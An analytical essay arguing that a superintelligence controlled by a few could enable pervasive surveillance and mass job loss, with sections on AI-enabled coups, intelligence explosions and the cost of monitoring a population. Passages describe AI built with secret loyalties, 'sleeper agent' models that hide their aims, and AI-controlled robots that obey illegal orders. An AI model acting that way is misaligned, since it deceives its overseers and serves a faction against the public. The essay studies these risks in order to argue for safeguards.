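# Surveillance and Mass Job Loss under a Superintelligence Controlled by a Few

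## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Much of the worry about such a system is that it would escape human control, but the argument here is about one that does exactly what its few owners want. Because it could read and interpret everything, its owners could use it to watch everybody. They could also manage without most people's labour, because it could do nearly every job. Everyone else would then have little privacy and little bargaining power. People who make this argument conclude that the public should have the final say over what a superintelligence does.

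Several writers have raised versions of this worry. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores a "tail risk" (an improbable but very harmful outcome) in which merely human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, the blogger dw2 (2025) argues that the few people who will control near-human systems deserve as much attention as the older problem of controlling the systems themselves. *Keep The Future Human* lists mass surveillance, which governments or private interests could use to control a population, and the end of democracy among the harms of advanced AI.

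In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone may build a superintelligence.
2. A small group may control it.
3. The system would let that group watch everyone.
4. The system would replace most human work.
5. The two harms would strengthen each other. People whose work nobody needs have less to bargain with when they object to surveillance, and people under constant watch find it harder to organise for a share of the wealth.
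6. Democratic control would prevent these harms or limit them.
7. So control of a superintelligence should be democratic.

The claims about surveillance and job loss support the conclusion independently, so someone who rejects one can still reach the conclusion from the other, though with less force. The claim that the two harms strengthen each other adds support but is not required. The argument does require the superintelligence, the small group that controls it and the benefit of democratic control, and without any one of these the conclusion does not follow. Democratic control might limit both harms and still be a worse choice than an alternative that limits them equally well with fewer drawbacks, so the argument is incomplete unless it compares democratic control with the alternatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) studies extinction and other permanent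 catastrophes, but its warning that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway also applies here, since evidence that an AI can read a billion messages does not show that only a few people will own it.

### What the terms mean

The definition of superintelligence is demanding. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a related idea called "powerful AI". Such AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, carries out tasks that take days or weeks by itself, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei warns that it could help governments repress their citizens and could cause mass unemployment, though he does not claim that either outcome is certain or even likely. Carvalho's scenario needs only human-level AI. Both harms could therefore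 begin before anyone builds a superintelligence. The argument uses superintelligence because it would give its controllers the greatest advantage over everyone else.

AI systems in late 2026 fall short of the bar, though unevenly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By Anthropic's own account, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model started from an empty folder, directed over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried that model, OpenAI's newest and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI,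 none met the group's standard for an employee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sees a similar split. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast gains in skills that matter for AI research, but when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers who expect superintelligence soon point to a steady trend and a feedback loop. Amodei argues that capability has risen smoothly for a decade and that AI now writes much of the code behind its own successors. A METR review of Anthropic's internal data, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), gives him some support. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined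 tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders must take a good deal on trust. Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that, on messy real work, AI completes far shorter tasks than the forecasts predict, and that the gap is growing. Much of this dispute depends on whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work that needs judgment.

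The argument depends little on when superintelligence arrives. Someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, can still accept that if anyone builds it, control should be democratic. A later date mostly makes the question less urgent. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critic argues that talk of superintelligence serves the people who build AI, because it turns immediate questions about corporate accountability, displaced workers and democratic governance into abstract puzzles. This is a fair objection to some writing on the subject, but it is weaker against this argument, which is about accountability, work and democracy. It is still a reason to check each step of the argument against what governments and companies already do.

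Concentrated control is a situation in which a small group can decide what a superintelligence does and nobody else can effectively stop or correct it. Five directors do not have concentrated control if a court can overrule them. The controller is the person, company or government body whose instructions the system follows. Amodei's list of worrying candidates begins with the Chinese Communist Party and ends with AI companies, including his own. Control can be concentrated even if there is more than one superintelligence. Amodei imagines several powers, each with its own AI and none able to defeat the others, and points out that each could still repress its own population. Rivalry between controllers is therefore different from wide access, in which many independent parties can run systems of roughly equal capability.

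Pervasive surveillance means the continuous collection and interpretation of most people's communications and movements, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. Storing recordings without interpreting them would not count. Mass job loss is a lasting fall in the demand for human labour across most occupations, which can appear as unemployment, collapsing wages, or both. It would include an economy in which everybody still has a job but earns a tenth of their old pay. One measure of this change is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

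Surveillance and mass job loss are linked because both weaken citizens' bargaining power, which is their ability to win concessions from rulers and owners by withholding work, taxes, military service or consent. A strike, for example, requires labour that employers need and workers who can plan it before employers find out.

Democratic control means that the people affected by a system can set, contest and change the rules for its use, directly or through accountable institutions. An election would not be enough if the winner could then use the system at will. The alternatives to democratic control are wide access, control by a trusted few, and a ban like the one proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter.

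### Why the system obeys

Amodei uses a thought experiment to separate the dangers. A country of 50 million people appears around 2027, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and a national security adviser has to say what is worrying about it. The country might have hostile aims of its own. It might follow instructions, and terrorists might hire some of its people. An existing dictator or company might own the whole country and use it to seize power. The country might be peaceful but so productive that it causes mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth. Or the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways nobody foresees.

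This argument concerns the owned country and the productive one, not the hostile country, where the fear is that AI will escape everyone's control. Sienicki and Sienicki write that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) also distinguishes AI systems that seize power from a group of humans who use AI to seize it from everyone else. On his account, even a human dictator loses influence over where civilisation goes if AI systems take over in the fullest sense, whereas a dictator gains influence if a few humans take over using an obedient system.

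The argument assumes that a superintelligence would obey whoever controls it. The question of who should be in control matters only under that assumption, since a system that ignores instructions will ignore a parliament's as readily as a company's. Making AI reliable would not remove the danger and could increase it, because a perfectly obedient machine would follow orders that people might refuse. Present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, Amodei observes, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be.

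Developers usually aim for less than obedience in this sense, since they commonly train their systems to refuse some dangerous or illegal requests. If a superintelligence refused to spy on innocent people and nobody could remove that refusal, the surveillance step of the argument would fail. So the argument has to assume that the controllers can remove such refusals or never train the system to refuse.

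The two dangers also call for different precautions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back. He means misuse by outsiders, such as cyberattacks. If the controller misuses the system, the controller is also in charge of the safeguards, so somebody else has to be able to enforce them.

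The people who control a superintelligence may later lose that control or give it up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a perfectly aligned system (one that reliably has the aims its makers intended) may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi reports another concern from the debate of late 2026, that strong forces may push people to hand the future over to AI deliberately, even if it is aligned. The argument sets both possibilities aside because it concerns what happens while the controllers are still in control.

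### Having the power and using it

"They could watch everyone" can mean that the controllers would have the power to do it, or that there is a real chance they would do it. People arguing about AI often switch between these two claims, which need different evidence.

Bales helps explain why merely having the power might matter. One person has power over another, roughly, to the extent that they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. This can be harmless, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales calls it domination when the power is illegitimate, and he suggests that one mark of illegitimacy is that the holder could use the power against people's interests or without responding to them. Domination here means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does. Bales writes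 about power held by AI systems, but the idea comes from political philosophy and applies at least as well to human controllers.

On this view, citizens are already worse off if their government could read all their messages, even if it has resolved not to, because their privacy lasts only as long as that resolve. Bales allows that some people will deny that an unused power disempowers anybody. For them, the argument has to show that controllers would probably use it.

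If the controllers' power is itself the harm, it is enough to show that the system would work and that no one could stop them. If only the use of that power is a harm, the argument also needs a view of what the controllers would want, which is much harder to know in advance. Decent controllers might be an adequate remedy for harmful use, but they would not end the domination, since they would still hold the power and the next controllers might not be decent.

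Job loss is a little different. An owner who could replace the whole staff but keeps them on still has a stronger position in the next pay talks, so merely having the power does some harm here too. But owners need less of a motive to use it, because lower cost is reason enough to automate a job, even for an owner with no desire for political control.

### What concentration adds

A harm counts in favour of democratic control only if concentrated control contributes to it. If the same number of people would lose their jobs, on the same terms, whoever controlled the superintelligence, job loss would still be a serious problem, but it would not be a reason to prefer democratic control. Concentrated control might make a harm possible, more likely, or worse, and these are separate claims.

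If control by a few makes a harm possible, the harm could not happen without that control, so one good counterexample would refute the claim. Amodei's peaceful and productive country is a possible counterexample for job loss, since nothing in that part of his story requires a single owner. A counterexample for surveillance would have to involve many independent parties that together watch nearly everybody.

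Such cases do not refute the claim that concentration makes a harm more likely. But that claim requires comparing the risk with and without concentration, and the size of the difference matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mass job loss has a 60 per cent chance under wide access and a 65 per cent chance under concentrated control. The claim would be true, but ending the concentration would leave nearly all of the risk in place.

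Concentration might also make the result worse without making it more likely. Two countries could lose the same number of jobs, but the unemployed would fare very differently if voters in one could tax the owners of the machines and the owners in the other answered to nobody. This kind of claim may be the easiest to defend for job loss, but it may also support a smaller remedy than the argument is meant to justify. If the problem is who receives the income, a tax that the owners cannot escape might be enough, without giving the public a say over the system itself.

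## How a small group could control a superintelligence

Control of a superintelligence by a few people would involve three separate powers: legal ownership of the system, the ability to give it instructions that it follows, and the ability to stop anyone else from interfering. A company that had only legal ownership might not control the system, because a government can seize a data centre, a court can order an owner to stop, and an engineer may have access that the shareholders lack.

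Different groups held these powers at OpenAI in November 2023. The board had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and tried to do so over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave en masse. Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder and cloud provider, had no formal control over the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Board members resigned and Altman returned. James O'Sullivan, who retells the episode in Noema, concludes that profit mattered more than the company's stated mission. The employees had leverage because OpenAI needed them, and a company whose AI did most of the work would have been less vulnerable to their threat.

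The ability to stop interference is the part of the premise that needs the most argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. So for each way control might narrow, we need to know who could have objected before and whether they still could afterwards.

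### The singleton

In the extreme case, nobody outside the controlling group is in a position to object. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

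A singleton could be a world dictatorship, but Bostrom's examples also include a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine. The definition requires a single agency at the top but does not specify how that agency makes decisions or treats people. People living under a singleton could pursue very different goals, as they do in a liberal democracy, and could set its policy through elected representatives. Bostrom also sees a singleton as a possible safeguard. It could end arms races, and if people created it early enough, it could stop a state or an elite from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or take enormous resources.

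A bad singleton would be dangerous because no independent society would exist outside it. When an ordinary state goes wrong, some of its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies can inspire reformers. Bostrom notes that none of these protections would work in a bad singleton, which might last for ever if surveillance and other security technology allowed it to suppress every internal challenge.

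A democratic world republic would be a singleton without concentrated control. Concentrated control could also exist without a singleton, as it would in the rival powers that Amodei imagines, each repressing its own people. The premise therefore does not require anyone to take over the world, which makes it much easier to defend.

### The cost of computing power

Few organisations can afford to build the most advanced AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A few companies also dominate the market. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate from 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through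 APIs, the interfaces that let other software call a model. Control is far from concentrated while these three companies compete for customers and answer to courts, but someone trying to concentrate it would need to capture only a few organisations.

Restricting access to computing power can also exclude rivals. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants democracies to stop selling them to the Chinese Communist Party. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on how data centres lend computing capacity to Chinese firms. Data centres in Asia then had spare capacity, while Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, allegedly delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. The high cost of computing power limits how many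 groups could control a superintelligence. It also helps governments restrain companies at home, since a developer that needs huge data centres cannot easily hide from a regulator or move out of reach.

Computing power determines how many copies of a system its controller can run. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) estimates that AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. A rival with the same model and a hundredth of the chips could run roughly a hundredth as many copies.

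### A lead that widens

A three-month lead would not normally let a company dominate its competitors, but it might if AI took over AI research. Chan and his 21 co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, examine the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. As AI systems get better at research, they act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds even better systems. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

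The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Researchers describe this balance with a number, *r*, called the returns to research effort. Progress slows when *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate when *r* equals 1, and accelerates when *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill used historical data on AI progress to estimate that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range, and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

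Researchers' need for chips to test their ideas may well be another obstacle. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if these experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A single training run can also take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, so the widening lead is no more than a serious possibility.

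If the loop did take off, a short lead in time would be a large lead in progress. If the leader worked at ten times today's pace and a rival stayed three months behind, the gap between them would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The rival would reach the same point three months later, unless the leader used the time to prevent it. Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop others from catching up, and Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage" for the same reason.

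Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no party can vastly outthink and outperform the others. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. People with privileged or secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a ruler who automated the main functions of the state would need fewer people to cooperate. They say none of this is certain. AI might surpass people in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give societies time to respond, and the checks could survive if the technology spread quickly enough.

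### Access and loyalty inside institutions

Even if several developers remained equally capable, control within each one could pass to fewer people. Forethought identifies three risk factors for a coup that relies on AI far more capable than today's. A few people could get exclusive access to capabilities that help in seizing power, such as strategic planning and persuasion. Institutions could replace their staff with AI loyal to their leaders personally. Someone could also build AI that appears to serve the law but is secretly loyal to one person or group.

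Executives or officials might restrict the newest systems to a handful of people for legitimate reasons, such as preventing theft or speeding up their own work. Chan and colleagues add that developers first use their research systems internally, and that much automation could happen out of outsiders' sight. This secrecy protects the public from criminals who would misuse a model, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice if insiders misused it. Forethought therefore wants developers to share their best capabilities with several independent parties and to secure their systems against their own senior executives.

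People can refuse orders, and replacing staff with AI would remove that protection. Forethought describes how a government could lose it without anyone planning a coup. In one of its scenarios, tension with a foreign power pushes a military to buy AI-controlled robots quickly. They are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has clearly settled which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then obey some illegal orders. Each decision had an ordinary justification, but the result is an army that one person can use against the constitution.

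Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk here, especially if AI has replaced the employees who might have discovered the loyalties.

Automation does not have to favour the person at the top. Forethought expects strong pressure for military and government AI to obey the law, established rules and ethical norms. An AI official that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better check on a president than a human official who fears for his job. Power is concentrated when the machines that replace people obey one leader, so it matters a great deal who writes their instructions and who can inspect them. Forethought believes that precautions could make the risk very low if work on them starts now, although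 it admits that a powerful leader might remove many of them.

### Who the controllers might be

Amodei ranks the possible culprits by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around them.
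3. Undemocratic countries with large data centres. Most of them cannot build leading models, but they could seize the data centres on their soil and run other people's models there.
4. AI companies. They have the models, the data centres and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They lack the legitimacy and the infrastructure of a state.

Amodei supports giving democracies AI for their defence. He puts them second mainly because he fears that an army of drones would need too few "fingers on the button" to operate it.

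The three powers help explain the ranking. Companies own the leading systems and give them instructions, but they rank last because a state can usually overrule them. Governments are much better at stopping interference because they have police, courts and soldiers, but the US government relies on private firms for the technology. The most complete control would come from a merger of the two, either because a government took over a leading project or because a company's systems came to run the government.

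Forethought gives AI companies more prominence than Amodei does, naming the leaders of frontier AI projects alongside heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They differ partly because Amodei considers the power each actor already has, while Forethought considers what much more advanced AI could add to it. A sufficiently capable system might give companies some of the force and planning they now lack. Amodei also has a stake in the ranking as the head of an AI company. He admits that this makes it awkward for him to rank AI companies, and he thinks their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

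An elected government does not automatically provide democratic control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as a way for people to keep a government's aims in line with their own, because politicians who ignore voters lose office. But those in power can also influence the public by limiting what people are free to say or do. If officials have much better AI than the public has, they gain an advantage over voters.

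### How close the rivals are

The most concrete objection is that no leader stays ahead for long. Several developers publish open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days these models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 177.

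Other measurements also put open models months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six months if an open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher to count as catching up. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The lag is often longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged the same model significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

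This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly on AI of the present kind, because one company would find it hard to dominate the world with a system that anyone could match within a year. But the measurements may make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on the public ones, and that leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. The most important comparison here is between what the public can download and what insiders can use, and nobody outside the companies can make it properly.

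The followers' pace may also depend on the leaders. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts chips and American companies get better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. If it does explain much of that progress, the gap is small partly because of how much access the leaders allow to their models.

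Close rivals might not prevent concentrated control, for two further reasons. First, downloading a model does not provide the data centres needed to run millions of copies of it, and Amodei argues that defence against a country of AI geniuses requires a force that is about as smart and as numerous. Second, a foreign rival's superintelligence protects people from their own government only if they can use it or the rival chooses to help them. The short lag makes a singleton less likely, at least while AI progress stays near its present pace, but it does much less to rule out concentrated control within a country.

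### Capability, power and self-interest

Another objection is that intelligence is different from power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define a system's power as its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people and institutions allow it to do. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations need time to adapt. On this view, the owners of a superintelligence might get better advice than anyone before them and still have no soldiers, police or authority over other people.

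Supporters of the premise concede much of this. Forethought says that two of its three risk factors require institutions such as governments and armies to use AI. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow even a generally superhuman system. The powerful AI that Amodei describes has no body, though it can operate existing machines through a computer. The claim that a capable system would make its controller powerful therefore needs its own evidence, and a company would find it difficult to turn that capability into power.

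Taking control would be easier for a head of state, since a government already has an army and a tax office. A would-be autocrat lacks staff who obey every order, but AI could provide them. Slow adoption would help by giving courts and legislatures time to set rules before AI replaced human staff. But Forethought expects competition to speed up automation particularly in armies and AI companies, where delay would help most.

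O'Sullivan argues in Noema that talk of superintelligence serves the companies, and this also affects who ends up in control. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a few. He adds that people have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the mid-twentieth century. A date that close justifies spending now but is far enough away to delay accountability.

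A prediction can be true even if an industry benefits from people believing it. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work for AI companies, ask governments to consider compulsory reporting, outside evaluators and limits on how fast companies can scale up automated research. Those proposals would reduce the freedom that O'Sullivan thinks the companies want, so they fit the accusation poorly.

His criticism may even support the premise he distrusts. He argues that predictions of superintelligence attract money and authority to a few firms, and that the race with China then becomes a reason to avoid democratic debate. If he is right, the belief that superintelligence is coming itself helps concentrate power. A company could gain a great deal of unaccountable power by convincing a government that it alone should build such a system, even if it never built one.

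## How superintelligence could make surveillance pervasive

To watch a whole population, the controllers of a superintelligence would have to collect information about people, interpret it and act on it. Collecting information has become cheap for reasons that have little to do with AI. Interpreting it and acting on it have always taken a lot of human labour, and the surveillance step of the argument depends mainly on the claim that a superintelligence could replace that labour.

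### Collecting, interpreting and acting

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) compares two jobs a private detective might do. One is to follow someone and report where they went, whom they talked to and what they bought. The other is to hide a microphone and report what they said. Phones, credit cards and email providers now collect the first kind of information automatically about almost everyone. Pervasive surveillance would also include the second kind, which is still expensive to gather because somebody has to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

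Cheap storage also lets watchers search old records, for example to find where a person was last year, even if nobody suspected that person at the time. Schneier expects AI to make conversations searchable in the same way, so a government could look for people who discussed a subject last month or are planning to attend a protest.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, collected far more than it could interpret. In the 1950s it wanted to monitor every telephone and radio link in the country, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of its records. Staff at first took notes on calls by hand. From 1978 their equipment could record calls automatically, but people still had to transcribe or summarize them. The phone-tapping unit almost quadrupled in size between 1968 and 1982, according to figures in the historian Jens Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. But by the early 1980s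 it still lacked the staff and equipment to carry out its orders inside East Germany, and in 1983 it had to give up its work against the West.

Letters caused a similar problem. *Schaubild Postkontrolle*, a diagram from the Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt, shows that the post office had to hand over all its mail to the Stasi. Stasi staff in postal uniforms filtered the letters by set criteria, as Stasi-Mediathek describes, but examined only some categories closely. They had machines to open the envelopes, but no machine to interpret what the letters said.

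Acting on the information took labour too. The Stasi secretly broke into homes, intimidated dissidents and "disrupted" opposition groups, according to the BStU, the German agency that looked after its files. Gieseke reports that one explanation for the Stasi's rapid growth in the 1970s is its turn to more labour-intensive ways of undermining opponents. AI has further to go in this work, because reading people's messages does not stop them from protesting. Amodei imagines armed drones that could follow every citizen, but a government would first have to build them. A government that already controls the banks could impose some penalties with software alone, such as freezing a critic's account.

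### What it would cost to read everything

The Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff at the end of October 1989, by Gieseke's count. East Germany had 16.4 million people, according to ASAP History's *The Stasi* (2020), so the Stasi had one full-time staff member for every 180 people. At the same ratio, a country of 330 million, roughly the size of the United States, would need about 1.8 million staff. At $60,000 each per year, they would cost about $110 billion a year.

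This ratio is only a rough guide to how many people such surveillance takes. It leaves out the 189,000 unofficial collaborators in the BStU's figures, who would bring it to about one for every 59 people. But it also counts all the full-time staff, and only about 51 per cent of them did operational work, even on Gieseke's broad definition. Guards alone made up 22 per cent.

All those people still could not listen to everyone. *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Mehl, Vazire and colleagues, 2007) estimated that women and men both spoke about 16,000 words a day, based on voice recorders that sampled the sounds around 396 volunteers for several days. At 150 words a minute, that is nearly two hours of talk. One person listening for eight hours could keep up with four or five speakers, so a country of 330 million would need more than 70 million listeners every day.

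An AI system could read the same words for very little money. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 1.33 tokens per word, the roughly 5.3 trillion words the whole population would speak each day come to about 7 trillion tokens. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading them would cost about $700,000 a day, or $260 million a year, which is less than 1/400 of the Stasi-style payroll.

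The word count is uncertain because the volunteers were all university students and differed greatly. The price matters more, because ten cents per million tokens suits a small, cheap model better than a leading one, and a superintelligence might cost far more to run. But the cost of reading would not reach $110 billion until the price rose to about $43 per million tokens. The controllers could also let a cheap model read everything and pass only the interesting parts to a better one. Understanding people in context would cost more. Rereading each person's last 30 days of conversation every day would cost nearly $8 billion at ten cents per million tokens.

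These sums cover only the reading, and someone would still have to pay for recording, storage, transcription and enforcement. People have already bought many of the microphones. Schneier points out that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening, although they do not yet save the conversations. Storing the words as text would be easy, at roughly 12 petabytes a year, a modest amount for a large data centre. Transcription would be harder, because microphones also pick up televisions, traffic and several people talking at once. Enforcement is the largest omission. The Stasi's payroll covered people who could follow or arrest a suspect, whereas $260 million would pay only for reading. The comparison therefore shows that interpretation could become cheap, but the $260 million is not an estimate of the full cost of a police state.

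Cheap AI analysis of surveillance data would remove a staffing limit that even the Stasi eventually reached. The Stasi's staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, but in January 1983 its minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a cap. Gieseke reports that Mielke blamed the strained economy and a shortage of young recruits, and added that such a large staff was itself a security risk. Growth slowed but did not stop until 1987. A government that used AI would have fewer employees to pay and fewer who might leak its secrets.

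### Opinions that nobody has expressed

Amodei fears that AI could identify people who oppose the government but keep quiet about it. He thinks a sufficiently powerful system could probably break into any computer in the world, then read and make sense of all electronic communications. It could do the same for in-person conversations if its controllers built or took over enough recording devices. He finds it "frighteningly plausible" that the system could then list everyone who disagrees with the government on any number of issues, even if nothing they say or do makes the disagreement explicit. It could also detect groups that were starting to become disloyal, so that the government could crush them early. Amodei calls the result a true panopticon, after a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and expects it to go beyond any surveillance in China today.

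He does not explain how the system would infer these opinions, but the obvious way is to compare people. Someone whose friends, reading and reactions resemble those of known critics is more likely to be a critic. Suppose that 70 per cent of people with a certain combination of habits oppose a new law. The system could estimate opposition in that group very accurately, but if it listed every member as an opponent, it would be wrong about 30 per cent of them. More data would allow finer comparisons, but these help only as far as people's habits reveal their opinions. So it seems more likely that AI could measure public feeling, or notice a group turning against the government, than produce a complete and accurate list of names.

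Fear would make disloyal citizens harder to identify. People conform and censor themselves when they know someone is watching, as Schneier notes, so loyal and disloyal citizens may start to say the same things. The system would then have to rely on signs that are harder for people to control, such as whom they confide in. It might also have recordings from before they learned to be careful.

### False alarms

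Even a very accurate system can accuse mostly innocent people if the people it is looking for are rare. Imagine that 33,000 of the 330 million are organising protests and the government wants to find them. Its system flags every organiser but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. That adds about 3.3 million innocent people, or 100 for every organiser. ("Innocent" here means only that someone is not organising a protest, which may not be a crime anyway.)

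| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | 330,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 33,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 330 | 99% |

If the system wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of innocent people, half of those it flags are innocent. If it checked everybody daily at that error rate, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag nearly 12 million people at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would often fall on the same people, because someone with unusual habits would look suspicious every day.

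False alarms also bring back some of the labour cost. If humans spent a week investigating each of the 3.3 million people in the first row, the government would need almost 70,000 investigators for a year. At $60,000 each, they would cost about $4 billion, roughly 16 times as much as reading everyone's conversations. A superintelligence could do much of this work, but the government would then have nobody to notice mistakes it made.

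A more intelligent system would avoid many of the mistakes that current surveillance tools make. Schneier concedes that these tools miss important things and get others wrong, but so do people, and the tools are improving quickly. A crude system might flag a joke, a line from a novel or a daughter who has borrowed her father's phone. A better one could recognise the joke, find the rest of the novel and identify the daughter's voice, because the records contain the information needed to interpret each case correctly.

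Surveillance records sometimes cannot show what a person will do. A woman who is considering joining a strike may not know herself whether she will. Two men may have the same friends and the same complaints, and only one of them may go on to organise anything. If the records on both men are identical, even a superintelligence cannot reliably tell which one it will be. More recording might reveal a difference between them, but it cannot reveal a decision that nobody has made yet. Arresting people before they act also makes errors harder to discover, because the government never learns what they would have done.

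Other errors come from what the ruler asks the system to find. The Stasi wrongly assumed that Western intelligence services were behind most political resistance, according to Stasi-Mediathek. In the early 1970s it believed a con man's invented story and classified 144 East Germans as elite Western agents, which led to many convictions. A superintelligence might have recognized that the story was false. But if a ruler defined every critic as a foreign agent and the system obeyed, it could accuse innocent people even if it applied the definition without error.

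A ruler might not mind false accusations, because they can be useful. In three large operations between 1953 and 1955, the Stasi arrested 1,200 people and called them all Western agents, although quite a few had only resisted the ruling party politically. Courts imposed long sentences, and the state executed at least ten people. The Stasi also used the arrests in successful press campaigns.

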